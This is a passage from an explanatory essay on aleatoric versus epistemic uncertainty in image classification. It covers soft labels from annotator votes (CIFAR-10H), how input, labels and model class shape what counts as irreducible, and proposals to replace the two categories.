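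Other experiments also suggest that part of the benefit comes from softness in general. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) adjusted label smoothing so that its labels were about as soft on average as those in CIFAR-10H. With 80 training pictures per category, the loss was 1.80 for hard labels, 1.73 for smoothed labels and 1.67 for votes. With only eight pictures per category, stronger smoothing did slightly better than the votes. Collins and colleagues varied the labels of 900 training pictures, and annotators had disagreed on most of them. Measured against people's votes on other pictures, the loss was 2.03 for hard labels, 1.60 for the better of two kinds of artificial soft label, and 1.33 for the CIFAR-10H votes.

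After fine-tuning, VGG's loss was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 when each picture received the average votes for its category, and 0.34 with each picture's own votes. So about 60% of the gain came from softening the labels and from knowing which categories people tend to confuse, and the rest depended on votes about individual pictures. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each picture the votes of some other picture, accuracy fell to 12%. But this also changed the majority labels, so that frogs were labeled "truck", for example, and the test therefore shows little about the value of the minority votes. A fairer test would swap votes only between pictures with the same majority label.

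### What a network learns when it learns the votes

If training on people's votes helps a network predict which new pictures will divide people, some of the disagreement must come from the pictures themselves, because a network can't predict a misclick from a picture. Training on votes also changed the networks' confidence, though their design stayed the same, so the training labels must be partly responsible for the networks' certainty about divisive pictures.

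But annotators can also disagree because some of them are wrong. If half of all annotators mistake lynxes for house cats, a network trained on their votes will learn to split its predictions between the two labels, and its uncertainty will match their disagreement just as if the photographs were ambiguous. The derivation works no matter what produced the votes. Among researchers who use this method, Singh and colleagues mostly attribute the disagreement to real ambiguity in the data, while Gheibi and Ghazizadeh say that it can reflect epistemic uncertainty.

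The fine-tuning experiment suggests that the votes are not quite the right label distribution. If the vote shares equalled p(y|x), and each original label were a random draw from that distribution, learning the votes should also be the best way to predict the original labels. But for six of the eight designs, the loss against the original labels was lower after fine-tuning on hard labels than on votes. The loss was 0.20 with hard labels and 0.21 with votes for VGG, and 0.14 and 0.17 for DenseNet. People seem to have been less sure about these pictures than the original labels warrant, as Ishida and colleagues also found when they estimated error floors from the same votes.

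The result was the opposite on a newer test set with the same ten categories, where training on votes reduced VGG's loss from 0.62 to 0.49. Networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, so lower confidence reduces their loss there, whether or not it reflects how ambiguous each picture is.

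## What counts as irreducible depends on what is held fixed

A network trained on annotators' votes learns how people label a thumbnail, regardless of why they disagree. Their disagreement reflects aleatoric uncertainty only if nothing they could learn would remove it. If the original photograph plainly shows a cat where the thumbnail shows a blurred animal, looking it up would remove the doubt. Critics use examples like this to argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not natural categories, because the same doubt can be either, depending on what a researcher treats as fixed.

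### Changing the picture or the labels

Gruber and colleagues work out what happens when a classifier receives a low-resolution copy x instead of a sharp picture z. They measure aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the label y. If a cat counts as 1 and a dog as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a cat. Provided that the copy contains no information about the animal that the sharp picture lacks,

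Var(y|x) = average of Var(y|z) + variance of p(cat|z),

where the average and the variance on the right are taken over all the sharp pictures that would shrink to the same copy. The average is the doubt that the sharp pictures leave open, and the variance of p(cat|z) is the doubt that shrinking adds.

For the blurred animal, p is 0.6, so the total is 0.24. If 60% of the possible originals plainly show cats and the rest plainly show dogs, shrinking accounts for all of the 0.24. If every original leaves a 5% chance of error, shrinking accounts for about 0.19. Someone who has only the thumbnail would call the whole 0.24 aleatoric, while someone who could fetch the original would call the part due to shrinking epistemic.

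Extra detail reduces doubt on average, but Gruber and colleagues prove that it can increase doubt in particular cases. Suppose that nine in ten of the originals that could have produced another thumbnail plainly show cats, and the rest show an animal under a blanket that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Given only the thumbnail, the probability of "cat" is 95%. A person who looks up the original will usually become certain that it shows a cat, but one time in ten the probability will fall to 50%.

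Extra detail also makes learning harder. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but they point out that adding features generally raises epistemic uncertainty, because a more complicated rule takes more data to learn. For example, a researcher who has 100 labelled animals and records only whether their ears are pointed might have about 50 examples of each ear type. That is enough to estimate the share of cats in each type to within about seven percentage points, but each type still includes both cats and dogs. If the researcher instead records enough features to distinguish 1,000 combinations, each found in only one species, the overlap disappears, but at least 900 combinations have no labelled example.

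*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) bases a procedure on this trade-off. A diagnostic system starts with the cheapest kind of data, such as a patient's medical record. If more than one diagnosis remains plausible, the system compares its two uncertainty estimates. When the epistemic estimate is at least as high, it requests more labelled training cases. Otherwise it requests another kind of data about the patient, such as laboratory tests. If no tests remain and more than one diagnosis is still plausible, it gives none. On real hospital records, a larger training set reduced the number of cases left undiagnosed because of epistemic uncertainty. The procedure relies on telling the two uncertainties apart, which is doubtful for the many methods whose estimates rise and fall together.

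How much uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the choice of labels. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. A network whose probabilities must add up to one may give each label 50%, but a network that rates them separately might give both 90%. Changing the labels also changes the entropy for the blurred animal, even though the pixels stay the same. With 60% on "cat" and 40% on "dog", the entropy is 0.97 bits. It falls to zero if "animal" replaces both labels, and rises to 1.77 bits if four equally likely breeds replace "dog".

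### A choice with consequences

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who write about the reliability of engineered structures, accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis". They conclude that the modeller chooses which term to apply to an uncertainty, and that the choice shows others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

Which term applies can also change over time. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies their argument to a chatbot that can ask its user questions. While the chatbot can still ask, its uncertainty about the answer is reducible and therefore epistemic. Once it stops asking, the same uncertainty is aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic again if the chatbot comes up with another question. The same would apply to an annotator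 who could click on a thumbnail to see the original image. The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard questioned whether hazard studies need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all, given how much the separation depends on the chosen models.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the separation useful. It shows which uncertainties someone could reduce, and it helps predict whether failures will occur together. Suppose a network classifies 100 thumbnails, each an independent toss-up. It will get about 50 wrong, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60. Now suppose there is an even chance that the network learned the wrong rule for dogs asleep on their backs. On 100 clear photographs of such dogs, the expected number of errors is again 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100. The modeller may be free to choose the term, but treating the missing knowledge as independent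 chance would badly underestimate the risk of 100 errors.

### Changing the class of models

What counts as irreducible also depends on how complicated a rule the classifier can express. For example, half the animals in a collection might be cats with medium-length muzzles, a quarter pugs with short muzzles and a quarter greyhounds with long ones. A classifier that separates cats from dogs using only one cut-off for muzzle length will get at least 25% of the animals wrong, however many examples it learns from. With two cut-offs, it could get them all right.

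Researchers disagree about what to call this 25%. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best classifier in the chosen class, since more data can't reduce that error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses a definition of this kind and notes that a richer model may find structure in what a simpler one treats as noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the 25% as epistemic because it comes from not knowing which class of models to use.

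Ensemble estimates match the first definition. If every member can use only one cut-off and is trained on plenty of data, they may all place it between the medium and long muzzles. They will then all give a pug a 67% chance of being a cat, since two thirds of the animals below the cut-off are cats. The entropy formula gives 0.92 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although the muzzle alone is enough to identify the animal as a dog.

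*JUCAL* acknowledges that ensembles of overly simple models make this mistake, but argues that the two definitions no longer conflict when the models are flexible enough. This is a good answer for image classification, where modern networks can express almost any rule. Gruber and colleagues object that researchers still can't ignore model uncertainty in general, because the relevant features may be missing or badly measured. But their objection is more about the input than the network. If a thumbnail has lost the decisive detail, no model can recover it, so the resulting doubt is aleatoric under both definitions.

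Allowing more flexible rules can make a prediction less certain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which every straight line that separates two groups of training points puts a new point on the same side. When they also allow curves, some of the rules that fit the same training points put the new point on the other side. The members of an ensemble can therefore agree about an image either because the training data determine the answer or because they can't represent the rules that would give a different one.

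### Three learners that all say 50/50

Definitions can conflict even when the picture, the labels and the class of models stay the same. The ICLR post describes a hypothetical learner that has narrowed the probability of a label to either 0 or 1. For the blurred animal, this would mean that the pixels either certainly show a cat or certainly don't, and the learner has no information about which.

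Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, and by that measure it is at its maximum here. Others, including Lisa Wimmer and colleagues, whose work the post discusses, require epistemic uncertainty to shrink as a learner rules out possibilities. This learner has only two left, so by that requirement its epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero. The table compares this learner with two others, using the entropy formula to measure disagreement.

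| What the learner believes about p(cat\|x) | Epistemic uncertainty by disagreement | Epistemic uncertainty by possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1, with even odds | 1 bit (the maximum) | Close to zero |
| It could equally be any number from 0 to 1 | 0.28 bits | The maximum |
| It is exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three learners give "cat" a probability of 50%, but the two measures rank the first two in opposite orders. Each ranking suits a different purpose. Disagreement indicates how much a learner's answer could improve if it were given the true p(cat|x), while the number of possibilities left indicates how much it still has to rule out. The learner that has narrowed p(cat|x) to 0 or 1 is as unsure as possible about the animal, but one correct label would determine which value is right. The learner that considers every value possible would need about 100 labels to estimate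 p(cat|x) to within five percentage points.

A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a picture lies from the training examples. The table doesn't have enough information to apply that definition because it shows what the learners believe about one picture but not their training examples.

### Replacing the two categories

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the confusion arises because two terms are used for too many quantities. They find that "aleatoric uncertainty" in Kendall and Gal's influential account can mean the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the entropy of the process that produces the training labels, the entropy of the process that produces the test labels, or the average entropy in the ensemble formula. These quantities can be equal in special cases, but they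 generally differ.

Their replacement starts with a decision and a *loss*, which measures how bad each possible mistake would be. A model's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve, calculated with the model's own probabilities. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical guess, uncertainty is the variance. If the model must output probabilities and the loss is the cross-entropy, uncertainty is the entropy. For a choice between cat and dog, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, uncertainty is the probability of the less likely animal.

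The reducible part is how much this uncertainty is expected to fall with more data. To calculate it, a researcher has to specify the loss, how the model learns and how the new data will be collected. The way the data is collected can make a large difference. If half of all annotators mistake lynxes for house cats, a network trained on unlimited labels from them would have an irreducible uncertainty of 0.5 about lynxes, whereas labels from zoologists would reduce its uncertainty to zero.

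Uncertainty can also rise as a model learns. A network that gives the blurred animal a 70% chance of being a dog has an uncertainty of 0.3. With enough thumbnails labelled with the true animal, it would learn that the chance is 40% for a dog and 60% for a cat. Its uncertainty would rise to 0.4, but its answer would change to "cat" and its error rate on such thumbnails would fall from 60% to 40%. This is why Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty, its performance and the spread of the labels used to test it. In research on hard images, the corresponding measurements are the entropy of a network's predictions, its errors and the vote entropy, which need not agree.

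Bickford Smith and colleagues also examined the epistemic term of the entropy formula in problems simple enough to solve exactly. With little data, the term was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, yet it is useful for choosing which examples to label next. They suggest that it is useful because it tracks what a model would learn from the next label better than what the model would learn in the long run. They recommend that researchers focus less on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which requires imagining unlimited data, and estimate how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

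The ICLR post accepts "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication, but recommends that researchers name the source of the uncertainty or the task the estimate is for. It cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits neatly into either category. It also cites evidence that the best uncertainty estimate for detecting wrong answers is not the best for deciding when to decline to answer.

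Naming sources works well for hard images because each source of disagreement responds to a different change in the labelling experiment. It also helps explain why people and networks might find the same images hard. Lost detail in a thumbnail affects both, and both can be unfamiliar with a species, but an annotator's slip doesn't affect a network trained on other labels. The approach by Bickford Smith and colleagues is more precise about what would reduce an uncertainty, but researchers still have to choose the loss, the learning method and the data. Both proposals require researchers to state what they are holding fixed, as defenders of the original distinction also ask them to do.

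### The explanation in a fixed form

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the label given the input, and call all other uncertainty in a prediction epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on what counts as the input, but it has a definite value once that is settled, just as a train's speed does once a reference point is chosen. The definition doesn't depend on the model, so the 25% error on pugs is epistemic however simple the classifier is.

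The input, the set of labels and the population of pictures all have to be fixed. Suppose the blurred animal has a 60% chance of being a cat in a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs. In an animal shelter's photo album with nine dogs for every cat, the same pixels would have only about a 14% chance of showing a cat.

Researchers must also decide what y stands for. It could be the animal that was in front of the camera or the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give. If it is the annotator's label, they must also fix the population of annotators. Gruber and colleagues treat the annotator's identity as a missing feature and note that including it would reduce the uncertainty. For example, if thirty people always call the blurred animal a cat and twenty always call it a dog, knowing which person was chosen removes the uncertainty about the label.

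Holding the annotators fixed also holds fixed what they know, so any ignorance that makes them disagree counts as aleatoric uncertainty about their votes. This may suit a researcher who wants to predict votes, but it can't explain why people disagree, because saying that the votes are uncertain only restates the disagreement. To explain it, we have to define y as the animal actually in the image and allow the annotators' knowledge to change.

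In this form, the aleatoric explanation for a hard CIFAR-10 image is that, among photographs like those used to make the dataset, the ones that would shrink to these pixels show more than one of the ten categories. Networks misclassify the thumbnail and people disagree about it because nobody can determine the category from the thumbnail alone, whatever their training. The epistemic explanation, for the same thumbnail and labels, is that nearly all of those photographs show the same category, but the networks, the people or both haven't learned to recognise it.

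If people or networks learned to identify the animals in new thumbnails of the same kind more reliably than the supposed ambiguity allows, that would refute the aleatoric explanation. Showing someone the full-size photograph would not, because that changes the input. The ambiguity is hard to measure because the same pixels will almost never occur twice, so researchers can't count how often a given thumbnail comes from a photo of a cat or of a dog. They have to group similar thumbnails, and a group that is too broad can look ambiguous because it mixes clear cats with clear dogs.

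A single image can also be hard for both reasons. Ambiguity sets the minimum error, and missing knowledge contributes to the error above that minimum.
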